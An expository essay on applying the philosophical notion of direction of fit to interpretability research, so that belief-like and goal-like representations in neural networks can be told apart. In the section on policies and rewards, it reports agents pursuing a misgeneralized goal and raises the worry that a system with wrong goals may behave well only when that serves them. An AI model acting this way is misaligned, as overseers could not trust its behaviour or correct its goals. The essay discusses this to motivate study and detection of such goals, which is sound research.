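# Direction of fit as a test for telling belief-like from goal-like representations in neural networks

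## The distinction and why it is applied to neural networks

Direction of fit is a term from the philosophy of language and mind for whether a representation or the world has to change when the two disagree. A person who believes it is raining should drop that belief on finding the sky clear. But someone who intends to water the garden should water it, rather than drop the intention just because the garden is still dry. Researchers apply this distinction to artificial neural networks because a network's internal states aren't labeled, and they want to know which ones work like beliefs and which work like goals.

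The standard illustration is from section 32 of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes around town buying things from a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective wrote "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake would be in his record, and he would correct it to "margarine".

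Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit". Austin (1953) had used it in *How to Talk*, four years before her book, for the narrower difference between finding a name to fit a given item and finding an item to fit a given name. He compared this to the difference between fitting a nut with a bolt and fitting a bolt with a nut. Both are ways of making an assertion, so both belong on the detective's side of Anscombe's contrast. The present use comes from John Searle, whose *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* retold the shopping story and gave statements and descriptions a word-to-world direction of fit, and commands, requests and promises a world-to-word one. His 1983 book *Intentionality* extended the scheme to mental states, giving beliefs a mind-to-world direction of fit, desires and intentions a world-to-mind one, and some states neither.

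The labels are easy to read backwards. "Mind-to-world" is short for "the mind is to fit the world". Frost (2012) points out in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* that anyone who thinks in terms of causes will naturally read it as influence running from the mind to the world, which is the pattern for desire. The tests that researchers run on networks are all causal, so this misreading is a real risk there.

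Frost also thinks that the whole idea is hopeless. He reads Anscombe as comparing a mistake in judgment, which is a state of mind, with a mistake in performance, which is an event. He thinks later philosophers wrongly turned this into a symmetrical contrast between two kinds of mental state. *Against representations with two directions of fit* replies that the shopping story does involve the same two items both times, the things listed and the things bought, with the priority reversed. A test on networks needs corrections to happen in different places for different states, but it does not need beliefs and desires to be mirror images. A test that assumes they are is open to Frost's objection.

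In Searle's version, both men leave the store with identical lists, a detail he added that matters a good deal for networks. Examining the lists therefore can't show which is which. The difference appears only when something goes wrong and someone has to decide what to correct.

### One content, two attitudes

One person can believe that there is beer in the fridge, and another, looking into an empty fridge, can intend to make it true. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, used this example in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. The two states have the same content, "there is beer in the fridge", but the belief tracks how things stand, while the intention changes what its holder does so that, if all goes well, there is beer in the fridge later. Searle likewise separated content from force in speech acts by writing them as F(p), where p is the content and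 F is the force with which the speaker puts it forward. For mental states, philosophers call the counterpart of F an attitude.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this distinction to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what AI systems are doing in terms people can understand. He argues that researchers need to identify both the propositions a system represents and its attitudes towards them. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the whole proposition is known, such as that a war has broken out, the system may be registering it as a fact or have it as a goal. Chalmers observes that existing work pays little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Mechanistic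 Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that whether and how the mechanisms of AI systems realise such differences is under-investigated.

Direction of fit might show whether a state is a belief or a goal when its content does not settle the question. The test is how the state behaves when it does not match the world.

The distinction can be applied to neural networks without first deciding whether they have minds. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and aims at 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a state can be called belief-like or goal-like if it plays the causal role of a belief or a goal. Belief-like states are descriptive representations, which can be true or false, while goal-like states are directive representations, which can be satisfied or unsatisfied.

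### What there is to find inside a network

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, with connections between them. Every connection has a number attached, its weight. Given an input, such as an image of a maze or a sentence turned into numbers, each neuron multiplies the values it receives by the weights on their connections, adds them up and applies a fixed function f to the sum:

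a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which feeds into the next layer. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network performs its task. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while each new input produces new activations.

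Chalmers locates a network's currently active beliefs and goals in its activations and its standing ones in its weights. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing belief. Probes and interventions of the kind described below work on activations, where a goal that stays the same from one input to the next might leave nothing for them to detect.

Engineers often call any pattern of activations a "representation", but philosophers set stricter conditions, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A state must reliably carry information about what it represents, the network must use that information to produce its output, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The first two conditions are not enough to make error possible, so most theories explain it in terms of function. On these theories, training selected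 the state to track some feature, and the state is wrong when it fails to do so.

Their worked example is whether a language model represents the grammatical number of a subject, singular or plural, before it writes the verb. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the model's activations, and tests it on sentences it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model might not use it. The researcher therefore erases or overwrites the number information during a run, leaves the rest of the activations alone, and checks which verb the model writes. Suppose the model had wrongly written a plural verb and the probe had predicted "plural". If pushing the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, the researcher has decent though defeasible evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject.

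Millière and Buckner describe how the same two methods worked on Othello-GPT, a model trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations. When researchers flipped the represented colour of a square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

A represented goal could also pass all of these checks. A representation of a destination's location carries information about the world, guides what the system does and can be mistaken. Passing the checks shows that a state has content, but not which direction of fit it has.

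### Policies, rewards and goals that come apart

Researchers often look for goals in networks that choose actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions for a simple case, a square grid with walls and one goal square. The state s is the agent's location. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

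Reinforcement learning trains a policy, here a neural network, to get a high total reward. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each step. Later rewards are usually discounted, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The training algorithm changes the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The algorithm uses the reward as a signal, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the trained network represents the reward or aims at whatever the designers were rewarding.

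Agents trained on the video game CoinRun can remain competent while failing at the intended goal. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which during training is always at the right end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports training agents this way and then moving the coin. The agents still ran competently to the end of the level, but missed the coin. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had fitted the training levels equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication, and adds that agents whose training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere. More varied training therefore removes this particular ambiguity, but only if someone thinks of the needed variation beforehand.

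Safety researchers have the same worry about systems whose mistakes would be more serious. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why watching behaviour is not enough to identify a system's goals. An agent may fail at a task because it is incapable, whatever its goals are, and a system with the wrong goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals.

Their own experiments illustrate the difficulty. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids by text, and some of the grids contained a key but no door to open. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The same moves could come from a pull towards keys, which would be goal-like, or from a false belief that it needed the key to achieve the goal it was given.

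Looking inside the network does not by itself solve the problem of the identical lists, because a belief and a goal can have the same content. Arghal and colleagues trained probes that recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate location of the goal square. They describe the map as the agent's beliefs about its environment, which is reasonable, since the prompt shows the model the whole grid. But an agent aiming at the goal square would need to encode its location, and an agent that merely kept track of everything in view might encode it too. Similarly, if a probe finds "cheese location" in the activations of a network that steers a mouse through a maze, the network may be steering toward the cheese, or it may encode the cheese only as it encodes the walls, while steering the mouse somewhere else.

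Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to map internal features onto beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, and that interpretability needs grounding in behaviour. This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but it is weaker against the direction-of-fit test, because half of that test is observing what the system does.

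### The criterion in two parts

The test applies to a candidate representation, which is a direction in activation space, or a set of activations, whose content a researcher has already worked out. The simple form of the test has an observation side and an action side.

- **Observation side.** Change the world so that it no longer matches the content of the state. If the state changes to match the world, that counts towards its being belief-like.
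- **Action side.** Change the state so that its content no longer matches the world. If the system then changes the world to match the state, that counts towards its being goal-like.

Searle described beliefs as having a "responsibility" to match the world, and the world as being at "fault" when a desire goes unfulfilled. The two-part test replaces these terms with things an experimenter can do and record. It works well on a thermostat. If the sun warms the room from 60 to 65 degrees, the temperature reading follows while the set point stays at 70. If someone turns the set point up to 75, the heater runs until the room reaches 75. The reading passes only the first part of the test, and the set point passes only the second.

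If someone instead tampers with the reading so that it shows 80 while the room is at 60, the heater shuts off and the room gets colder. The reading is belief-like, and it has also changed the world, as beliefs do when people act on them, but it has not brought the room to 80 degrees. To count as goal-like, a state must therefore have effects that bring about its own content, and an experimenter needs a way to distinguish this from coincidence.

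The observation side has a similar weakness, because goals also respond to the world. A shopper who learns that the store has run out of butter may drop the intention to buy any. A network that pursues cheese through a maze has to track the cheese, so its target will shift whenever an experimenter moves the cheese, and the observation side alone would classify that target as a belief. Both parts of the test need revision before they can classify the states of anything much more complicated than a thermostat. Philosophers who tried to define direction of fit by what a state is disposed to do had already encountered some of the same problems in the human case.

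## Defining direction of fit by what a state is disposed to do

Philosophers who treat direction of fit as a norm hold that a false belief is at fault and an unsatisfied desire is not. The usual wording comes from Mark Platts, who set out the view in *Ways of Meaning* (1979) without endorsing it. Archer's *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* quotes the passage, in which falsity is "a decisive failing in a belief" and a reason to discard it. If a desire is unsatisfied, that is not yet a reason to discard it, and the world, "crudely", should change to fit the desire instead.

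Frost points out a difficulty with saying that the world should change to fit a desire. There is no moral sense in which it should change to fit somebody's desire to murder out of curiosity. He also imagines someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans and protests that they ought to fit. The protest is petulant, because jeans can't notice the problem or do anything about it. Frost concludes that the demands for fit fall on a person, who should revise the belief or carry out the intention.

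In a trained network, there is no obvious person to whom these demands would apply. Its activations are numbers computed from the input and the weights, and no evident rule requires an activation to be 0.2 rather than 0.7. Before saying that the network ought to have revised its belief, a researcher would have to decide that it had one, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Some philosophers derive a norm from the function that training gave a state, but that needs a separate argument.

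Even in people, the norm may rest on non-normative facts. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) compare it to the wrongness of murder, which depends on non-moral facts about the killings that count as murder. Likewise, if beliefs should track the world and desires need not, some non-normative difference between them must explain why. An experimenter can look for that difference in a network without deciding what the network ought to do.

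### Smith's causal version

The best-known proposal about what the difference is comes from the philosopher Michael Smith. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defended a view that goes back to David Hume, on which beliefs never move anyone to act without the help of a desire. The defence needs a clear line between the two, and his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) draws it by what makes each state lapse and what each state makes its holder do. "Very roughly, and simplifying somewhat", for any proposition p:

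- A belief that p tends to go out of existence when its holder has a perception with the content that not-p.
- A desire that p tends to endure when its holder has such a perception, and it disposes the holder to bring it about that p.

Smith mentions a perception because facts that nobody has noticed don't dislodge beliefs. In a machine, the perception becomes an input. Suppose that a network steers a mouse through a maze, and that a researcher has found a candidate representation R with the content "the mouse is in the top right corner". The mouse is actually in the bottom left. With p standing for that content, Smith's account gives two conditionals to check:

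1. If the network receives input showing that p is false, R stops representing p.
2. If R represents p while p is false, the network's outputs tend to make p true.

If R records where the mouse is, observing the mouse in the bottom left will change R, and R will not cause the mouse to move to the top right, so only the first conditional holds. If R is the mouse's destination, the same observation will not change R and the mouse will head for the top right, so only the second holds.

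A network without memory computes all its activations afresh from each input, so none of them literally endures from one step to the next. For such a network, "R endures" has to mean that the next computation produces the same content again.

### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Sobel and Copp object that many beliefs do not lapse when, on Smith's account, they should. Fred sees storm clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but he is still sure that it won't rain. Nicole is sure that God exists, though she admits that the problem of evil makes it appear otherwise. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. Sobel and Copp ask whether Smith must say that Fred and Nicole merely wish their claims were true, and that Jim does not believe his.

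Smith can avoid calling these states desires, because on his definition a desire has to do more than endure. Fred is doing nothing to keep the rain away, and Jim is not trying to make 2 + 2 equal 4. Their states satisfy neither of Smith's conditionals, so his definition leaves them unclassified. That is still a defect in a definition of belief, and it matters for networks because training could fix in the weights a fact that held in every training example. A network trained only on mazes with solid outer walls might go on representing those walls as solid when its input showed a gap.

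Desires can also lapse when Smith's account says they should endure. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but she changes teams often, always based on who has been winning. Her desire that the 49ers do well disappears once she sees them losing. One might reply that Sue really wants to root for the winner, whoever that is. Sobel and Copp answer that she can satisfy that desire only by forming another, that a particular team win, and this second desire is the one that fades. Smith had suggested that a desire that p might also show itself in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery with p as the prize. But Sue wants her team to beat its opponents, and a win awarded by lottery would not give her that.

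In Frost's simpler counterexample, his desire that a car be red now tends to disappear when he sees that it isn't, since he sees that he can't have what he wants. The evidence shows both that p is false and that nobody can change that. An experimenter can separate the two by choosing a content that is false but still achievable, such as the mouse being in the top right corner. This deals with the car but not with Sue, because her team could still win. A network might similarly drop a destination when the route turned out to be long, even though that target had been guiding the mouse until then.

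### What counts as a perception that not-p

Smith uses the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not-p" because an account of what belief is can't assume that some states are already beliefs. To say that someone perceives that the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet, but a perception with that content is only an appearance, which she may or may not trust.

Sobel and Copp argue that a belief need not tend to disappear when things merely appear otherwise. Drivers on hot, dry roads often see what look like puddles ahead, but an experienced driver has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The appearance dislodges her belief only if she takes it to be accurate, which is itself a belief. Requiring the perception to count as evidence for her also brings in another belief, the judgment that it is evidence.

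They also consider letting the new state be any state with the content not-p. But then a state's lapsing would no longer show that it had been a belief, because desires and intentions can lapse in the same way. A new desire not to visit Paris can displace an intention to visit Paris, and settled contentment with never having seen Paris can displace the desire to see it. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) accepts that Smith's account is circular and recommends returning to a normative reading, which doesn't help with activations.

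The circularity is a smaller problem for an experiment than for a definition, because an experimenter can fully describe the image or sentence they introduce without using the concept of belief. But the problem raised by the puddles returns in another form. A language model given the sentence "Paris is in Italy" might process it as a joke, a mistake or a line of fiction, and its representation of where Paris is might not change. Before concluding that this representation is not belief-like, the experimenter has to know whether the model took the sentence at face value, which depends on the model's other belief-like states.

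One way to find out is to check whether the same input changes other things that depend on p, such as the model's answers about which currency a visitor to Paris needs. The experimenter then classifies several states together, using each to help interpret the others. This is legitimate in a measurement as long as the results could have disagreed. Sobel and Copp leave room for something similar. They reject only the attempt to explain belief and desire by direction of fit alone, and they expect a successful account in terms of functional roles to include other differences, such as the inferences each state enters into.

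### Whether there is one idea here

Frost's doubt about symmetry is more fundamental than these counterexamples. He developed it in a chapter called "On the Very Idea of Direction of Fit", a title he reused for a 2014 article. He argues that there is no single relation that gives both directions when its terms are swapped. Such a relation would explain why there are exactly two directions. Every belief is either true or false, but an intention may have nothing to be measured against. In Anscombe's example, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it, so he never begins the purchase that was supposed to match his intention.

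Frost finds Smith's causal version lopsided as well. It gives a belief only one disposition, to lapse on contrary evidence, but gives a desire two, to endure through such evidence and to move its holder to bring p about. Smith holds that no state could have both directions of fit, but nothing he says rules out a "besire", a state that would lapse on contrary evidence and meanwhile moves its holder to make its content true. Frost adds that dispositions can be combined in endlessly many ways, and that Smith partly agrees, since Smith says in a footnote that he prefers to talk about whole packages of dispositions.

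This is a strong argument against treating the two directions as a complete and symmetrical scheme. It is a much weaker argument against using the dispositions to sort a network's states, because a researcher can still measure each disposition separately. However, the researcher can no longer infer that a state is goal-like from the fact that it is not belief-like, and needs separate evidence that the state is disposed to guide action.

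### Repairs, and whether they apply to simple systems

Several philosophers have tried to improve on Smith's account. A revision that requires a system to have attitudes about its own attitudes is of little use here, because many networks, including a typical maze network, have no evident attitudes of that kind.

Lloyd Humberstone's repair does require them. In *Direction of Fit* (1992), he located the difference in background intentions that people have about their own beliefs and desires. Frost gives his two formulas, in which B stands for believing, W for wanting, ¬ for "not", and the slash for "given that":

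Belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

Desire: Intend(p / Wp)

On this account, a believer intends not to believe p, given that p is false, and someone with a desire intends that p come about, given that she wants it. Frost objects that people can be alienated from their desires, as when someone has a craving but doesn't intend to satisfy it. He also finds the account circular, since an intention is itself a state with a world-to-mind direction of fit. Networks raise a more basic problem, because a maze network can steer toward cheese with no intentions about its own states. Even in a language model, a researcher would have to find these background intentions before testing anything else.

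Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, raises a problem for Humberstone similar to a standard objection to Smith, and returns to a normative account, which brings back the difficulty about activations. His later paper, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, contains an idea that applies better to neural networks. Gregory argues that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. To allow for this, he treats direction of fit as a contrast between two roles, sensitivity to evidence and the power to motivate, and lets a single state play both. For example, wanting to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* would be sensitive to evidence about whether there is a reason to read it, and would motivate reading it. The two roles involve different propositions, and Gregory agrees that it would be deeply problematic for one state to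 play both toward the same proposition.

A maze network presumably has no beliefs about reasons, but one of its states can relate to two propositions. For example, the observation side of the test alone would classify a cheese-seeking network's target as a belief. On Gregory's approach, the target may be sensitive to evidence for one proposition, "the cheese is in this square", while promoting another, "the mouse is in this square". Each side of the test therefore has to specify which proposition it is about.

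Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, distinguishes belief from desire without appealing to attitudes about attitudes. A person who believes p regards p as true, and a person who desires p regards it as to be made true. Velleman insists that regarding p as true is not a further judgment that p is true, since that judgment would require another, and so on forever. Similarly, young children want things long before they have the concept of being worth wanting, which counts against analysing a desire as the judgment that its object is good.

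Velleman's description could therefore be true of a very simple system, but it doesn't specify anything an experimenter could measure. On his description, mind-to-world states include more than beliefs, because someone who assumes p for the sake of argument, or fantasizes that p, also represents p as being the case. Velleman later called all such attitudes "acceptance", and said that belief differs from the others in aiming at the truth.

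Archer's "two-content analysis" brings this closer to a test. Someone can keep assuming that p after learning that p is false, so an account based on revision wrongly excludes assumptions from the belief side. Archer proposes that when to revise an attitude depends on its aim, while its direction of fit depends on the inferences it can enter into. "The office door is shut" and "if the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away" together imply that Professor Smith is away. If the command "Shut the office door!" replaces the first sentence, the conclusion no longer follows. In inference, beliefs, assumptions and fantasies behave like the statement, and desires behave like the command. For example, a fan who pretends to be Harry Potter at a convention can validly infer, within the fantasy, that Voldemort killed his parents.

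"Two-content" refers to Archer's distinction between the bare proposition, which a belief and a desire may share, and the proposition together with the attitude towards it, which determines what follows. A system can pass this test without having attitudes about its own attitudes, but it must draw inferences, so a thermostat cannot pass. In a network, a researcher could set R to p and see whether the system treats the consequences of p as facts. If R is the mouse's destination, setting it to "top right" should not make the network behave as if the mouse had already arrived. The result would need to be interpreted carefully in a system that plans, because a planner may also work out what would follow if its goal were achieved.

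Of the repairs to the definition, Mikhail Kissine's fits experiments best. *Direction of Fit* (Kissine, 2007) starts from a weakness in Searle's appeal to responsibility. Suppose one person believes that it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to rain, and the day stays dry. In both cases the world didn't turn out as the person had in mind, and saying that the responsibility lies in different places doesn't explain how the belief differs from the desire.

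Kissine explains direction of fit by which way causation has to run. A belief about a particular thing is satisfied only if the way that thing is presented to the believer caused the belief. An intention is satisfied only if it causes what was intended, through control processes that start the movements, compare the results with what was expected, and adjust. He gives the example of a man who intends to drink a beer but is forced to drink it by ropes and pulleys, in a way that looks just like drinking it intentionally. The man's intention is not satisfied, even though the outcome matches it, because the intention did not guide the outcome.

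None of this requires attitudes about attitudes. It also adds a requirement to the simple action side. If p comes about after a researcher sets R to p, the researcher still has to show that the system steered towards p and would have corrected for disturbances along the way. Kissine's condition does not cover desires in general, because a desire for a glass of water is satisfied no matter who brings the glass. This restriction matters little here, because a state that steers a mouse through a maze is more like an intention than a wish.

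### A working definition

With these repairs, the two sides of the test can be restated for a candidate representation R and a content p:

- **Observation side.** Give the system input showing that p is false but still achievable, in a form that demonstrably affects its other states. R is belief-like with respect to p to the extent that it changes to match, and that the system treats the consequences of p as facts while R represents p.
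- **Action side.** Set R to p while p is false, and compare what happens when R is set to other contents. R is goal-like with respect to p to the extent that the system then brings p about from different starting points and around obstacles. In separate runs without the intervention, R should also survive the news that p is still false.

The separate runs are necessary because a researcher who is holding R in place can't see whether it would have lapsed.

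This definition is causal, since it refers only to what changes R and what R changes. It is also comparative. Saying that a thermostat's reading is more belief-like than its set point is informative even if neither is a belief or a desire in the full sense. What changes R and what R changes are measured separately, so there are four possible results.

| When input shows that p is false | Effect of R on whether p comes about | Result | Example |
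|---|---|---|---|
| R changes | None | Belief-like | A thermostat's reading |
| R endures | The system steers towards p | Goal-like | A thermostat's set point |
| R changes | The system steers towards p | Mixed | A "besire" |
| R endures | None | Undecided | Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 |

Finally, further evidence can overturn a result reached with this definition. A state that doesn't change in response to contrary input may still be belief-like if the network has discounted the input, as the driver discounts the puddles. A state that seems to promote its own content may be a prediction that helps bring about what it predicts. Each such explanation needs its own check, because the test would be worthless if researchers could use them to dismiss any unwelcome result. A researcher who says that the network discounted an input should be able to show that its other states didn't respond to the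 input either, and that R changes when the same information arrives in a form the network relies on.

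## What makes an internal state a directive

The working definition counts a state as goal-like with respect to p if setting it to p makes the system bring p about. This assumes that the state represents p. But many internal states make a system do something without representing anything to be done, so evidence that a feature affects a network's behaviour is not enough to show that the feature represents a goal.

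Naturalistic theories of representation aim to explain content without presupposing norms or minds, and most explain it by what a state is for. On these theories, a state has directive content if its function is to get its consumer, the part of the system that uses it, to bring about some condition. The theories differ on where a state's function comes from and how demanding that function has to be.

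### Directives as states with a job

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from biological function. The proper function of a type of thing is, roughly, what earlier things of that type did that explains why the type kept being reproduced. It need not be what they usually do. The eyeblink reflex may usually go off when nothing is about to enter the eye, but keeping things out is still its function because that is why the reflex spread. States can therefore fail at their functions, which is how Millikan explains misrepresentation.

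On her account, a representation is directive when one of its proper functions is to guide the mechanisms that use it into producing the condition that would satisfy it, as a blueprint guides a builder. Desires have this function because of how they worked on the occasions that explain why systems for forming and using them survived. A desire can therefore be directive even if most desires go unsatisfied, and even if nobody can satisfy it, as with a desire to square the circle.

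The consumer of a directive has to produce the condition it represents, while the consumer of a description relies on that condition. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet is descriptive because an umbrella has to be there for the belief to help its holder stay dry in the way the system was designed to work. The belief does not have the job of putting one there. This contrast doesn't need the symmetry that Frost attacked, and Millikan allows that a single state can be both descriptive and directive.

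Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) keeps the central idea but drops the requirement that every representation have a separate producer and consumer. This suits neural networks, where it is often hard to say which part of the later processing is the consumer. Shea starts with the jobs of the whole system, which he calls task functions. In the definition that the philosopher Egan quotes from the book, an output is a task function if the system produces it robustly and either someone designed the system to produce it or the output has been stabilised by evolution, by learning or (for an organism) by its contribution to survival.

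Shea then asks how an internal state R helps the system perform its task functions:

- If R helps by bringing about a condition C, then R has the directive content "produce C".
- If R helps because C holds when R is active, and this explanation does not depend on R's having produced C, then R has the descriptive content "C obtains".

The second condition needs the exception because any effective directive makes its own condition more likely. Without the exception, a state whose function was to get sugar would automatically count as a report about sugar too. Shea also says, less formally, that activating a directive would be pointless if its condition already held, whereas a description is useful because its condition already holds, or probably will by the time the system acts.

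The same state can describe the world at one time and direct action at another. Rats have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular location. Shea imagines a rat that has planned a route and now activates the cell for the next location as a target, moving to reduce the difference between the target and its current position. The cell would mean "I am at this location" when the senses activated it and "move to this location" when it served as the target. If a network worked this way, an experimenter who tested a representation at only one stage of processing could easily be wrong about its role at another stage.

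Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, observes that we don't know what makes a state an instruction rather than a description. For example, a state that makes an agent turn left could be an instruction to turn left, or it could be a description of turning left as having a certain value. This problem matters especially for networks trained by reinforcement learning. Butlin presents a "Liberal View" as the default position on directive content, which is the content of representations that serve as instructions to the systems that use them. He argues that an alternative, the "Strict View", has much in its favor.

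Many networks compute a number Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Two facts favour treating the internal state that represents Q(s, left) as a description of value rather than an instruction to turn left. First, the same estimate can lead to different actions. If Q(s, left) is 0.8, the agent turns left when Q(s, right) is 0.5 but turns right when Q(s, right) is 0.9. Second, the estimate can be mistaken, since turning left may lead to much less reward. If there is an instruction to turn left, it comes after the estimates are compared.

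### States that only trigger behaviour

Millikan's and Shea's conditions determine which kind of content a state has. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks what makes a directive state a representation at all. The challenge, posed by the philosopher William Ramsey, is to explain what a state has to do inside a physical system to function as a representation.

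Ramsey thought that a good account of representation should fit the things people ordinarily call representations, such as maps, without implying that representations are everywhere. He complained that scientists often count mere receptors as representations. Receptors are states that some condition in the environment reliably activates. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but we wouldn't say that it has the job of representing them.

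This debate has mostly been about states that carry information about the world. Ward extends it to directive states, meaning any states that shape what a system does. Desires and intentions are directive states that represent something, whereas a trigger is one that reliably brings about a specific behaviour without representing anything.

Ward takes her first example of a trigger, the heart, from the philosopher Carolyn Price. The heart's contractions move the blood, which distributes oxygen and nutrients, but it would be strange to say that they represent a command to distribute them. Her other example is a spinal motoneuron, a nerve cell that connects the spinal cord to a muscle. When it fires, the muscle becomes more likely to contract. The firing causes the contraction, and saying that it also represents the command "contract!" adds nothing.

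An account of directive representation has to exclude these but include cases such as furniture assembly instructions, the footprints painted on the floor of an airport body scanner, and the ultraviolet markings that guide insects to the right part of a flower. Ward argues that the usual accounts of representation don't clearly apply to directives. On some accounts, a representation tracks something in the environment, but a directive need not track anything. On others, a representation stands in for an object in reasoning, as when someone imagines packing items into a box, and it is less clear what a directive would stand in for.

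A third approach, from Tyler Burge, is more useful to Ward. Burge holds that perception, unlike mere sensation, depends on constancies, in which a representation stays the same while the stimulation varies. For example, a perceiver can represent an object's size as the same while the object moves closer. Ward looks for a similar constancy in action.

### Price and the flagellum

Price proposed an account of directive content in *Functions in Mind* (2001). She thinks attributing a goal should help explain why a behaviour was appropriate. Someone who raises an arm may be waving to a friend or shielding their eyes from the sun. Because the movement has no single function, we explain it by citing the goal the person represented on that occasion. The movement of the blood always has the same function, so there is no goal for the heart to represent. On one reading of her view, a system has directive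 content if its consumer selects movements that serve different functions on different occasions.

A bacterium moves using its flagellum, a whip-like tail, sometimes to escape danger and sometimes to reach food or light. Ward objects that, because these movements have various functions, this reading of Price's condition implies that directive representations would have to control them, however simple the bacterium was inside. Ward rejects this implication because a system could produce one behaviour for several purposes without representing any of them, and Price's condition ignores the internal states that cause the behaviour.

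The objection is at least as strong for a maze network. A left turn may take the mouse toward cheese in one maze and out of a dead end in another. This will be true of almost any network that solves mazes, however it works internally.

Ward also considers a second reading, on which different internal states must cause the same movement when it serves different functions. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar. Different dances can produce the same flying movements, which take a bee to different places depending on the wind. This reading does make internal states matter, and it correctly counts the dance as directive, but Ward thinks it does so for the wrong reason. She thinks the dance is directive because one dance can lead bees to one location through whatever flying the wind requires.

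The two explanations give different answers for a navigational system that always guides an animal back to its birthplace to mate. Price says that the system has no goal to represent, since its movements always have the same function. Ward imagines that it contains a state that makes the animal swim when it is in water and fly when it is in the air, always toward its birthplace. Attributing a destination to this state would help explain how the animal keeps getting there. Ward's answer seems better, and systems with only one goal are common in machine learning. A network trained only to find cheese may still represent that goal, even though it has no other.

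### One outcome, different behaviours

Ward concludes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a causally specific contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. She calls such a state "decouplable" from any particular behaviour.

Her main example is a state of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, that causes a monkey to grasp things. Suppose the state always produced the same finger movements. Then we could explain the grasping by tracing the causes from the state to the muscles, and calling the state a representation of grasping would add little. Now suppose it produces different movements depending on where the hand starts, what shape the object is and whether any fingers are injured, and that activity between the state and the muscles adjusts the grip if the object is slippery. The movements have little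 in common except that they all end with the object in the monkey's hand. Attributing the content "grasp" to the state explains how the monkey manages this despite the variation.

"Causally specific" means, roughly, that fine-grained changes to the state produce fine-grained changes in the outcome. This excludes states that merely make an outcome possible. For example, some states of the cerebellum keep the body balanced, which is necessary for throwing a ball. But balance is also necessary for many other actions, so these states do not represent "throw the ball".

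A state may always have produced grasping through the same movements because nothing ever got in the way. On Ward's account, it is still a representation if it would have produced other movements after the loss of a finger or with an obstacle in the arm's path. Watching the system in its normal surroundings therefore can't settle whether a state qualifies. Researchers have to change the circumstances or know enough about the mechanism to predict what would happen if they did.

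Outcomes and behaviours can be at any level of detail. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the grocery store, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Grasping is an outcome relative to finger movements and a behaviour relative to getting a drink.

The motoneuron fails Ward's condition because it can cause contraction in only one way, by releasing a neurotransmitter where it meets the muscle. The heart also fails, because it can only contract. A flashing yellow traffic light passes because drivers can be cautious in several ways, such as slowing down, listening for other cars, or keeping a foot over the brake.

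Ward's condition is stricter than Shea's. Shea would count a motor program for one fixed movement as directive if producing the movement helped explain how the system performed its tasks. He objects that Price's account can leave such programs without any content, although they are important in explaining behaviour, and the same objection applies to Ward's account. But someone looking for goals has good reason to prefer the stricter condition, because a state that produces the same movement in all circumstances is little help in predicting where the system would end up in new ones.

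### Objections to Ward's condition

One objection is that any state will pass the test if we divide behaviours finely enough. The motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions, and releasing neurotransmitter at one set could count as a different behaviour from releasing it at another. Similarly, the heart's beating 80 times a minute could count as a different behaviour from its beating 90 times. Ward points out that Burge's constancies have the same problem, because moving an object a millimetre farther away could count as presenting a new stimulus.

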